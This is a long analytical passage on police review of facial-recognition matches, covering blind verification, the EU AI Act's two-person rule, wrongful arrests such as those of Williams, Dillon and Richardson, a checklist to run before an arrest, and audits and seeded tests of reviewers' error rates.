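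The size of the overlap among police reviewers is unclear, but some cases are certainly harder than others. In tests by Edakoth and colleagues, volunteers accepted more than twice as many false matches in the highest score band as in the lowest. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* also warns that the software tends to fail on hard cases, where people may be unable to correct it.

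The 95% agreement is also an assumption, and may be too pessimistic. In the experiment by Howard and colleagues, volunteers who saw the label "same person" still rejected three-quarters of the false matches. But they had little reason to defer to the label. A junior officer who checks an experienced colleague's written conclusion may agree with it far more often.

If the unit sends only matches for a second review, the colleague can guess what the operator decided even when the answer is hidden. The unit should therefore mix in searches where the operator answered "none of these", and the colleague should review the whole shuffled list, not just the chosen face. If two reviewers each pick a stranger from 30% of target-absent lists, and their choices scatter evenly over ten faces, they will pick the same stranger on fewer than 1% of those lists. If one lookalike attracts every wrong choice,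 they will pick the same stranger on 9%.

Requiring both reviewers to agree also loses true matches. If each independently accepts 90% of them, both accept 81%. A third blind reviewer could settle disagreements, which would raise that figure to 97%. But if the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, it would also raise the share of false matches accepted from 4% to about 10%. That might be worthwhile in a search for a missing child, but before an arrest, a disagreement should count as "cannot tell".

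Several people can sign off without each making an independent check. Detroit's police department told Michigan Public that it had introduced "three independent sign offs" after a wrongful arrest (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024). If each person can see the earlier signatures, the later ones may add little.

### The two-person rule in EU law

Article 14(5) of the AI Act prohibits acting on an identification from a remote biometric system until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. There is an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. Police must therefore follow the two-person rule unless such a law exempts them.

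*Recital 73* of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the rule exists because of the harm an incorrect match can do. The two people who verify a match may include the system's operator and may work for the same organisation. Having the system log both verifications can be enough, and the rule should not cause "unnecessary burden or delays".

Neither passage requires the second person to be unaware of the first person's answer. A force could arguably comply by having an operator click "match" and a colleague read that answer and click "match" too. In the example above, that arrangement could let through 19% of false matches instead of 4%. A national law or a technical standard could rule this out by defining "separately" to mean that the second person decides without knowing the first person's answer.

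Article 26(10) covers retrospective searches, which the Act calls "post-remote". The European Commission's *Article 26* forbids police to rely solely on the system's output for any decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person. An arrest surely counts as such a decision, and the rule has no exception for countries that have lifted the two-person requirement. Police must also document each use in the case file.

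Police need authorisation from a judge or a similar authority, within 48 hours at the latest, for a targeted search for a suspect or convicted offender. The initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence is exempt. This exemption probably covers a search for a robber shown in a still from a shop's camera.

The rule's effect depends on how "solely" is interpreted. If a reviewer's agreement is enough to satisfy the rule, it will prevent very few arrests, because police normally have somebody look at the candidates anyway. A stricter reading would require evidence from outside the face comparison, but the text does not settle which reading applies. The duty also will not take effect for some time. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that this year's postponement covers the whole part of the Act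 that contains both articles.

### Evidence that only repeats the match

An officer can tell corroboration from repetition by asking whether an innocent lookalike would have produced the same evidence.

| Evidence | Would an innocent lookalike often produce it? |
|---|---|
| A second reviewer agrees | Yes |
| An officer who knows the offender by sight recognises the photograph | Yes |
| A witness picks the suspect from a line-up | Yes |
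| The suspect has the same sex, age and build | Yes, because lookalikes tend to share these |
| The suspect's fingerprint is on an object the offender brought | No |
| The suspect's phone was at the scene at the time | No, unless the suspect lives or works nearby |
| The suspect has the stolen goods | No |

The line-up is the most dangerous of these because it looks like new evidence from a human being. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), from a lawsuit backed by the American Civil Liberties Union, explains how it goes wrong. If the offender isn't in the gallery, the search returns a lookalike. Police then put the lookalike's photograph among fillers chosen to resemble him. The lookalike is therefore likely to resemble the offender more than the fillers do, and an honest witness with a fairly good memory will tend to pick the lookalike.

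The experiment by Argueta and colleagues supports this, because students picked the top-ranked stranger more often when he came from a larger gallery. Florida's shared police database, which the ACLU complaint describes, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, about 1,600 times as many as the largest gallery in that experiment.

An invented example shows how little such a line-up proves. Suppose a match has a 50% chance of being right, and a witness would pick the real offender from a line-up 60% of the time and an innocent lookalike 40% of the time. A pick then raises the chance that police have the right man only from 50% to 60%. If police had found their suspect through a tip-off instead, an innocent suspect would look less like the offender, and the witness might pick him only 10% of the time. A pick would then raise the chance from 50% to 86%.

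According to the complaint, a witness picked the wrong person from a set of photographs in more than half of the 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false face matches. These cases show that a witness's agreement is a poor safeguard, but not how often such line-ups fail, because nobody counts the ones in which a witness rejected a lookalike and police dropped the case. In two other cases, an officer who compared the pictures mistakenly confirmed the match.

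### Robert Williams in Detroit

The expired licence photograph described earlier made Williams a suspect in a theft from a watch shop, although neither search algorithm had listed his current licence photograph. Police obtained a line-up identification, arrested him in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. According to ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, his lawsuit alleged that the detective misled the magistrate who approved the warrant by leaving facts out of the application.

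Police should have stopped pursuing the arrest before the line-up. They had a weak candidate from a bad picture, and the ACLU complaint lists the case among those without meaningful independent corroboration. The analyst could have told the detective that the missing licence photograph was a reason for doubt. The line-up could not resolve that doubt because it tested only whether Williams looked like the thief.

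The city settled in June 2024 and agreed to pay Williams $300,000, as Newsday (2024) reported. The settlement also changed police procedure. The ACLU of Michigan lists two central rules:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely on a face search result, or on a line-up that directly follows one.
- Police may not hold a line-up based solely on a face search result. They first need independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime.

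The settlement goes further than Article 26(10) because it explicitly covers line-ups. An officer cannot arrest someone based only on a match and a witness's line-up identification, and cannot ask a witness to make that identification until there is other evidence against the suspect. According to the ACLU complaint, Indiana also prohibits arrests based only on a match and a line-up.

The settlement also covers old cases. The ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) gave the department 180 days to audit the cases in which a face search had led to an arrest or a warrant. According to a summary by the ACLU (2024), the audit goes back to 2017, and police must tell the prosecutor if the only evidence was a match, or a match plus a line-up. The prosecutor can then tell the defence. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years, and the department may not weaken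 these protections during that time.

Officers could disagree about what counts as "independent and reliable evidence". One might decide that it is enough for a suspect to live two streets from the shop, although thousands of other people live there too. The rules also focus on evidence against the suspect, when evidence in the suspect's favour may be easier to find. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a false match and a line-up. She was eight months pregnant, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that the suspect in the surveillance footage was not. Comparing her with the footage would have been enough to stop the arrest.

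### Angela Lipps and the Fargo investigation

In July 2025, police arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee while she was looking after four children. Officers investigating bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, had requested the arrest. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lipps had never been to North Dakota. She spent nearly six months in jail and lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills.

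A Fargo detective used a match from another agency to get a nationwide warrant, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), a software vendor's summary of news coverage. Lipps is suing for $10 million. The police deny breaking the law, which is not the same as claiming that the match was right.

The investigation should have stopped at the warrant application. The detective had a name from another agency and a suspect who lived in another state. An obvious question was whether she had been in North Dakota on the dates of the fraud. Travel, phone or payment records might have shown this, and finding nothing would have been a reason to wait. Distance makes a false match more likely and gives the detective something specific to check, although it doesn't clear a suspect by itself, since people do travel to commit fraud.

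Handing the match from one agency to another made the error harder to catch. The agency that runs a search may assume the detective will investigate the name, while the detective may assume the agency has already confirmed the person's identity. The officers who make the arrest see only a valid warrant. The force that requests the warrant therefore has to see the original pictures and the full candidate list, not just a name.

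The mistake could also have been corrected after the arrest. In *Wrong Woman Jailed 13 Days For Triple Fatal Crash*, a commentary that also discusses this case, The Civil Rights Lawyer complains that Lipps sat in jail for months while nobody checked whether she was the suspect. This is an advocate's account, but the length of her detention suggests that no one treated the question as urgent.

### Three arrests in Jacksonville

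Lawsuits and news reports in 2026 described three wrongful arrests that involved police in and around Jacksonville, Florida. The most detailed account is the ACLU complaint on behalf of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, more than 300 miles from Jacksonville. No court has yet tested the complaint's allegations, but many of them refer to police records.

In November 2023 a man tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. An officer photographed a screen showing the restaurant's footage, and those photographs apparently became the probe image. In them, the man's face was turned away and partly in shadow. The restaurant manager told the investigator the man was a regular customer. On 15 December a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office reported that Dillon was "a 93% match", apparently without saying how many other candidates the search returned.

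The investigator phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon denied everything, said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and described a scar that ran from his hairline to his nose. In January an analyst searched number-plate records for his two vehicles and found no record of either in the county around the date of the crime. Two days before that result, an officer had shown six photographs to the manager, who said she was "100%" sure of Dillon, but nobody showed any to the child.

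The investigation then stalled for six months. At the end of July 2024 the investigator applied for a warrant and, according to the complaint, left out the plate search, the phone call, the distance and the manager's remark about a regular customer. Police arrested Dillon at home on 26 August. Prosecutors dropped the charges in October.

The case against Dillon should have stopped on 15 December, before the line-up. By the end of the phone call, the investigator knew that the offender was a regular at the restaurant and that Dillon lived 300 miles away. A man who regularly visited a restaurant that far from home would almost certainly leave some trace of his visits. Denials and camera records of a car are weaker evidence, since guilty people also deny things, cameras can miss a car, and a suspect can borrow one. The scar was just as easy to check as the visits. If the picture was too poor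 to show whether the man had one, it was also too poor to support a match.

The police deny that they relied on the software alone. According to Biometric Update, they say that two witnesses picked Dillon's photograph, but the complaint describes only one, the manager. Two picks from a line-up built around the match would have had the same weakness as one. The sheriff has said publicly that a face search result is not enough for an arrest. The Jacksonville Beach police department points out that prosecutors decide whether to seek a warrant, but prosecutors can't weigh evidence that the application omits.

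The department already had a written policy that officers should not act "solely" on search results, which were "strictly investigative leads". The policy did not define what else officers needed, so an officer could easily have thought a line-up was enough. The word "solely" in Article 26(10) could fail in the same way.

Jalil Richardson's arrest suggests that a line-up can fail even when the witness has met the offender in person. A man in Jacksonville had unknowingly bought a stolen car from someone in a supermarket car park. Officers compared surveillance footage with Richardson's photograph and, according to his wife, called him an "85% match". The buyer then picked him from a line-up. But Richardson's timecards put him at work in North Carolina, nearly 400 miles away, as Action News Jax reported in *Charlotte father of 10 says Jacksonville police AI misidentification cost him*.

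Before the warrant was issued, someone should have asked Richardson's employer where he was that day and dropped the case on the basis of his timecards. Instead, he spent 33 days in jail in North Carolina and another 50 in Jacksonville, and lost his job and home. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.

The third man, whom reporters call Nick, is a father of two from Jacksonville. After a sting operation, a deputy arrested him for soliciting a child online. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) reports that the deputy had relied on the software instead of fully investigating the crime. The ordeal cost him $45,000, according to an earlier report, *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026).

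Where he lived was not much evidence for or against him, because the offence took place online. Police should have looked for a link between him and the account or device the offender used, and without one they should not have gone on to arrest him. Webster-Bass also reports that prosecutors did not add the deputy to their list of officers with doubtful credibility, because the list covers dishonesty, not mistakes. Such a list will therefore miss an honest officer who trusts the software too much.

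### A checklist before an arrest

These checks apply to retrospective searches, where police don't yet know who committed the crime. A live alert usually concerns someone police already want, so the main task is to confirm the person's identity and check that the grounds for arrest are still valid.

| Step | What police do | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the search | Open the original picture, the full candidate list and the suspect's other photographs | The picture is below the minimum quality, or nobody can explain why the suspect's other photographs are missing from the list |
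| 2. Verify blind | Have a second reviewer judge the same shuffled list | The reviewers disagree |
| 3. Describe the offender | Write down what is known apart from the face, such as habits, scars and movements, before opening the suspect's record | There is too little to test any suspect against |
| 4. Try to clear the suspect | Compare that description with the suspect's body, home, work and travel, and ask for the suspect's account if it is safe to do so | A contradiction remains that nobody can explain |
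| 5. Find corroboration | Look for a link to the crime that an innocent lookalike would not have | There is no such link |
| 6. Hold a line-up, if it would still help | Use a witness who saw the offender well and an officer who does not know which photograph is the suspect's | The witness picks a filler or nobody, and the other evidence is weak |
| 7. Write the application | Include the picture's quality, the rank, the meaning of the score and everything in the suspect's favour | The full account no longer gives grounds for an arrest |
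| 8. Get approval | Have a supervisor from outside the investigation read the underlying file | Any step is incomplete |

The order of the checks matters most for the line-up. Police can look at a plate record or a timecard again, but they cannot reliably repeat a line-up with the same witness, because a witness who has picked an innocent man may later remember his face from the photograph instead of from the crime. If police hold the line-up after the other checks, fewer innocent people appear in one.

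Steps 3 and 4 are separate so that the officer can't adjust the description to fit the suspect. In the Dillon case, "regular customer" would have been written down before anyone looked up where Dillon lived. With the record open, an officer who is already convinced can more easily decide that the manager must have been mistaken.

Step 4 would have exposed the problem in the Dillon, Richardson and Woodruff cases, and probably in the Lipps case. Williams's case should have failed at step 1, and Nick's at step 5. This is a favourable test, because the steps come partly from these same cases. Still, most of the missed checks were ordinary police work, which is encouraging. According to CaraComp, the Washington Post examined eight wrongful arrests and found that police had skipped at least one basic investigative step in each.

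When another force is holding the suspect after an arrest, the investigating force should compare the suspect with the original pictures and follow up any alibi within a day or two, and certainly before moving the suspect to another state. Richardson was in custody for 33 days before his transfer, which was ample time to check an alibi with an employer.

### What strict rules cost

Police have a serious argument against these safeguards, because they often search for a face when they have no other lead. In a street robbery with one clear picture and one good witness, there may be no fingerprint, phone record or stolen property to find. Under Detroit's rules, officers could not even show the witness a line-up, and a robber whom the software had correctly identified might go free and rob somebody else. Suspects can also flee, threaten witnesses or sell what they took while an officer waits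 for records. Asking a suspect for an account may prompt a guilty one to destroy evidence.

Face searches have produced many useful leads. The New York Police Department made 2,878 arrests from them in its first five years of using them, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That figure counts arrests, not convictions, so it doesn't show how many were right. It also doesn't show how many would have failed a stricter test, because officers may have found corroboration in many of those cases anyway.

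The extra work looks manageable. New York's figure works out to about 576 arrests a year. If the checklist took three hours for each, it would take about 1,700 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job in a very large force. The total would be higher because officers would also check names that they then cleared, but even three times as many names would need only about three full-time jobs. Delay is a weaker objection in the cases described here. Police arrested Dillon more than eight months after the match, and nobody worked on the case for most of that time.

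The loss of cases with no corroboration is harder to answer, because some guilty people will escape. The benefit depends on how reliable the force's matches are. If five in six are correct, a rule that blocks 60 arrests for lack of other evidence would spare ten innocent people and let 50 offenders go, at least for now. Many people would reject that trade-off for a violent crime. But a line-up would not reliably separate the innocent people from the offenders, and a blocked arrest does not end the investigation. Officers can still look for better footage, ask about the suspect's movements, or wait for another offence to produce a fingerprint.

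A force could allow a narrow exception when delay would put someone in immediate danger. A senior officer would authorise it, record which checks were missing and have colleagues complete them while officers looked for the suspect. In many such cases officers could find, question and watch the person without arresting them. They would still need lawful grounds for any detention, and they could release a suspect the same day if evidence such as a timecard showed the person had been in another state.

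## Testing and auditing the review

A police force can follow every step of that checklist and still not know how many false matches its reviewers let through, because their mistakes are rarely discovered. To measure its error rate, the force has to keep records good enough for an outsider to retrace each decision, and test its reviewers on faces whose identity it already knows.

### What to log

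An auditor should be able to rebuild the screen as the reviewer saw it and follow the case from there.

| Entry | What it contains | What an auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Probe image | The original file, every edited version, who submitted it and why | Whether somebody altered the face or searched with a poor picture |
| Settings | Software version, threshold, gallery and its size, maximum list length | Whether a change in results came from the software or the reviewers |
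| List shown | Every candidate in screen order, with ranks and scores and the time they appeared | Which faces the reviewer rejected, and what the reviewer knew |
| First judgment | The answer, the confidence and the time taken | What the reviewer thought before seeing the score |
| Later changes | Each new answer and the reason for it | How often reviewers switch to the software's first choice |
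| Second review | The second answer and what that reviewer could see | Whether the verification was blind |
| Police action | Who received the name, any line-up, stop, warrant or arrest, and the corroboration held at that moment | Whether officers acted before finishing the checks |
| Outcome | Right, wrong or unresolved, and the evidence that settled it | How often accepted matches were right |

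The outcome is the hardest entry to fill in. An arrest or charge does not establish whether the match was correct, because the match may have led to it. A fingerprint on something the offender brought would, but many cases have no such evidence. Suppose later evidence confirms 300 of 1,000 accepted matches, disproves 15 and leaves 685 unresolved. A force that counts the unresolved matches as correct will report an error rate of 1.5%. The rate is 4.8% among the resolved matches, and it would be 70% overall if every unresolved match were wrong. The force can narrow that range by thoroughly investigating 50 unresolved cases chosen at random. It should also investigate a random sample of "none of these" answers, which nobody would otherwise look at again.

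A log like this also stores the faces of thousands of people whom reviewers have rejected as matches. Bot Mutiny reports that British inspectors found this year that forces had kept custody images they should have deleted, and a carelessly managed log could lead to the same problem. But if the log holds only reference numbers, nobody can replay the review once the gallery image has been deleted. A workable compromise is to keep a sealed copy of each list where the face search software cannot reach it. Auditors and the defence can open the copy, and the force deletes it after a fixed period.

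### Why an override rate says little

The override rate, the share of possible matches that reviewers reject, is the easiest figure to calculate from the log. Suppose two units each review 1,000 possible matches, 900 of them true and 100 false.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| False matches rejected | 100 | 0 |
| True matches rejected | 0 | 100 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Names passed on | 900 | 900 |
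| Wrong names among them | 0 | 100 |

Unit A has done its job perfectly, while unit B has made the results worse than if nobody had reviewed them. The override rate cannot separate the two because it adds together two different things:

override rate = (share of matches that are false × share of those rejected) + (share of matches that are true × share of those rejected)

The override rate can also change when the reviewers' behaviour does not. Reviewers who always reject 80% of false matches and 5% of true ones will override 42.5% of the matches they see if half are false. If better software reduces the false share to one in ten, they will override 12.5%. At one in 200, the recent figure for live alerts in London, they will override about 5%. A manager who saw only the falling rate might conclude that the reviewers had stopped checking.

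Override rates are more useful for comparing colleagues who draw their cases at random from the same queue. If one reviewer rejects 2% of matches and the others reject about 12%, somebody should test that reviewer. But even a careful reviewer may reject nothing. If one alert in 200 is false on average, an officer who handles 200 alerts will have nothing to reject about 37% of the time.

Blind verification provides a better measure without extra work. When two reviewers give different definite answers for the same list, at least one of them is wrong. If that happens on 12% of lists, their average error rate is at least 6%. The true rate may be much higher, because two reviewers who agree can both have chosen the same lookalike.

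### Seeded tests with known answers

The force has to know the right answers beforehand to find out which matches reviewers wrongly accept. In a seeded test, it mixes cases with known answers into the reviewers' ordinary work without telling them. This measures how they perform routinely with the software's output in front of them, rather than how well they can do when they are trying hard in an announced examination.

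The National Physical Laboratory's method for testing the software would also work for testing the people who review its results. The force photographs volunteers, ideally with an ordinary shop camera so that the stills are as poor as real ones, and searches for them in the real gallery. For half the tests, it adds a reference photograph of the volunteer to the gallery. For the other half, it checks that the gallery holds no picture of the volunteer, so the search produces a target-absent list. The faces on this list are as hard to reject as those on a real one because the same software chose them from the same gallery.

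Old cases take less work to turn into tests, but they are suitable only if something other than a face comparison established who the offender was. If the answer recorded as correct came from an earlier reviewer's mistake, reviewers who spotted the mistake would be scored as wrong.

The lookalikes on a seeded list are real people with custody photographs, so a wrong answer must never reach an investigation. The case number should carry a hidden marker that sends the reviewer's report to the testing team and keeps any name from reaching an investigating officer or an intelligence record. Test cases also should not enter the queue ahead of an urgent search, such as one for a missing child. The reviewer learns the correct answer some days after the test, which is feedback that reviewers seldom get from real cases.

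Live alerts need to be tested differently, because a false alert planted during a real deployment could send officers after a passer-by or distract them from a genuine match. The force can instead put the usual crew in a parked van with their radios and phones, replay footage of volunteers, and end each case once the crew has made its decision.

Such a test will overstate to some extent how well officers catch false alerts. If one alert in 200 is false, a force would need 20,000 alerts to present 100 false ones, which would take nearly ten years at the Metropolitan Police's 2024–25 volume. The test therefore has to contain a much higher proportion of false alerts than officers see on the street, and people catch errors more easily when errors are common. The force should publish the proportion it used along with the result.

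### How many cases a test needs

Suppose reviewers accept 20 of 100 seeded false matches. The best estimate of their error rate is 20%, but another 100 faces would probably have given a slightly different number. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share accepted (0.2), n is the number of false matches (100) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.211 ± 0.078, or about 13% to 29% of false matches let through by reviewers.

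If reviewers' true error rate were 3%, they would still have a chance of just under 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰) of catching 100 false matches in a row. A force whose reviewers accept none of the 100 can therefore rule out error rates much above 3%, but it cannot claim that they make no mistakes.

| Seeded false matches | 95% interval if reviewers accept 20% | Highest likely rate if they accept none |
|---|---|---|
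| 20 | 8% to 42% | 14% |
| 100 | 13% to 29% | 3% |
| 400 | 16% to 24% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 18% to 23% | 0.3% |

These figures assume that the answers are independent. If five reviewers all judge the same 20 faces, the force has 100 answers but only 20 faces, and one close lookalike can fool all five reviewers. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between answers to the same face, those 100 answers provide about as much information as 45 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 11% and 34%. Using 100 different faces avoids this problem.

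A unit that runs 400 searches a month could add 20 seeded ones, increasing its work by 5%. That makes 240 a year, half of them target-absent, which is enough to give a useful figure for the unit. But if six reviewers share them, each sees only 20 target-absent lists, too few to show much about one person, as the top row of the table shows. The unit can therefore use seeded tests to monitor its overall performance and the longer annual test described earlier to decide who may review.

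Like the annual test, a seeded test must include true matches as well as false ones. If the force wants to compare groups, such as Black women and White men, it needs at least 100 false matches for each group. A total of 100 spread over eight groups would hardly be worth analysing.

### What inspectors found in 2026

Three sets of official findings this year concern how police handle matches, mostly whether people followed the procedure. This matters because even the best review can't help if an officer ignores it.

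When the bias in the British national search algorithm became public, the Home Office wrote that the police were confident their training and processes protected the public from it. It nevertheless asked HMICFRS, the inspectorate for police forces in England and Wales, to examine the matter with the Forensic Science Regulator's support, according to the *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*. The inspectorate published its report on retrospective searches in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, some investigators did not know that a search result was intelligence, not evidence, and some did not make enough other enquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied on results so heavily that they took inappropriate action.

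These are failures by the investigating officer, the last person who could have caught a wrong match. "A small number" is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases the inspectors looked at. According to CaraComp's figures, about 216,000 retrospective searches returned a possible match in the year to March 2026. If officers acted wrongly on one in 1,000 of those, there would be more than 200 cases a year.

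The Home Office's confidence is also weakened because review could reduce the number of mistakes without narrowing the racial disparity. If reviewers caught 80% of the false candidates that the laboratory found at a threshold of 0.80, wrong names would still go forward in 1.1% of searches for Black volunteers and 0.008% of searches for White volunteers. The rate for Black volunteers would still be well over 100 times the rate for White volunteers. Review narrows that ratio only if reviewers catch a larger share of the false matches in the group where the software makes more of them, and only a seeded test with results broken down by group could show whether they do.

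The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, has been auditing police forces one by one. Its report of 18 August found mixed results and called for clear senior oversight of staff who use facial recognition, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* adds that the ICO audited five forces and that they complied better in live use than in retrospective searches. This may seem odd, since retrospective reviewers have more time. One explanation is that a live deployment is public, with an authorising officer and a published result, while a retrospective search is done at a desk and may leave no record outside the file.

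A good audit result does not mean that reviewers are accurate. The ICO (2025) reported a high level of assurance after auditing South Wales Police and Gwent Police on staff training, the retention of personal information and the forces' assessments of privacy risks. But it said that its audits focus on governance and the use of personal data, and do not assess the technology in detail. A force could do well in such an audit even if its reviewers accepted half of all false matches.

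On 17 November, New York City's Department of Investigation published a report on the police department's use of face searches. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* describes gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, although the police department largely complied with the city law requiring it to publish its surveillance policies. The police replied that they were reviewing the report.

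The department's rules require a second team member to look at a match and a supervisor to approve it before it goes to detectives. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) reports that about a third of the Intelligence Division's searches went without the supervisor's review. It also gives a total of about 26,000 analyses for 2025, but attributes these to another unit, the Facial Identification Section. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) attributes all 26,000 to the Intelligence Division. The proportion is safer to use than the widely repeated figure of 8,700 unchecked searches, which is a third of 26,000 and so holds only if *Facial Recognition Systems* is right.

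The protection those missing reviews would have given depends on whether the supervisors would have compared the faces blind. A department could tell how much its reviews protect people by logging what each supervisor could see and how often they disagreed with the analyst.

Other allegations about the same division show why the log has to connect related searches. In an August 2025 letter, the Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, wrote that a unit within the Intelligence Division was producing matches after the Facial Identification Section had found none. The Society also accused the unit of not documenting its searches properly. A detective who receives the result of a repeat search needs to know that the first team found no match.

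CaraComp reports that investigators also violated department policy by searching with photographs of well-known people who resembled the person they were looking for. Such a search returns people who look like the celebrity, so a reviewer may correctly judge that a candidate resembles the picture, even though it shows somebody else. An auditor can discover this only if the log keeps the original image.

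### When to retrain, change the threshold or stop

A force should decide how it will respond to bad results before it sees any, because afterwards it will be tempted to explain them away. Suppose it allows reviewers to accept at most 15% of false matches, the standard used earlier for the pass mark. In a test of 100 false matches, the whole 95% interval is below 15% if reviewers accept eight or fewer, and above 15% if they accept 22 or more. A result from nine to 21 doesn't settle whether they meet the standard.

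The 20 acceptances in the example therefore don't prove that the unit has failed. But a match can lead to an arrest, so the force should have to show that its reviewers meet the standard, and it hasn't shown this. It should run another few hundred seeded cases within weeks. Until it has, a blind second reviewer should check every match.

Which remedy to choose depends on who made the errors and on which faces.

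| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| One reviewer clearly fails while colleagues pass on similar lists | Take the reviewer off live cases, retrain, and test again with new faces |
| Most reviewers accept the same few lookalikes | Use a stricter threshold, a smaller gallery or a higher minimum image quality |
| Reviewers catch false matches but reject too many true ones | Retrain, and check whether a review prompt is causing it |
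| Reviewers often switch to the software's first choice, and the switches are usually wrong | Retrain, and stop showing the score until they pass |
| Wrong matches that survive review fall much more heavily on one group | Use a stricter threshold for everybody, and suspend searches if the gap remains |
| The supplier changes the algorithm or somebody changes a setting without a test | Suspend until both the software and the reviewers have passed one |
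| The log cannot show how police got from a match to an arrest | Suspend that unit's access and review its past arrests |
| Police arrest or detain someone on a false match | Suspend searches under the same settings and procedure until an outside reviewer has found the cause |

Retraining reviewers can't teach them to tell near-doubles apart, though it is the most popular remedy because it is inexpensive and uncontroversial. In the laboratory's tests, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than 90% of the false results and lost few true matches. No course for reviewers has had nearly as large an effect. The force still has to test the new threshold on its own probe images, which are of poorer quality, before deciding whether to adopt it.

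Essex Police has shown that a force can suspend its system. It paused its live facial recognition cameras after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, before the regulator arrived to audit it, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The National Physical Laboratory and Cambridge University have since evaluated the system, and Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* suggests that their reports could allow a relaunch. Pausing, evaluating and then relaunching is roughly the right order. But an evaluation of the software does not cover the officers who review its alerts, so the force should test them too before it restarts.

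Automatic suspension should be narrow. The main objection to it is that a single wrong arrest could shut down a tool that finds violent offenders every week. If one unit is at fault, another can take over its searches, and if a threshold is at fault, the force can keep searching at a stricter one. Searches for missing children could continue throughout, because a wrong identification there leads to a phone call rather than an arrest.

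The people who run the searches should not decide when to resume them. They are under pressure to produce leads, and in 2024 that pressure led to the reversal of a stricter national threshold within a month. A senior officer from outside the unit could make the decision after reviewing the test results, and be required to publish both the decision and the results. The force should also inform the regulator, the ICO, within days. Police chiefs knew of the bias in the national algorithm in September 2024, but the ICO learned of it about 14 months later, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and police bodies. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).
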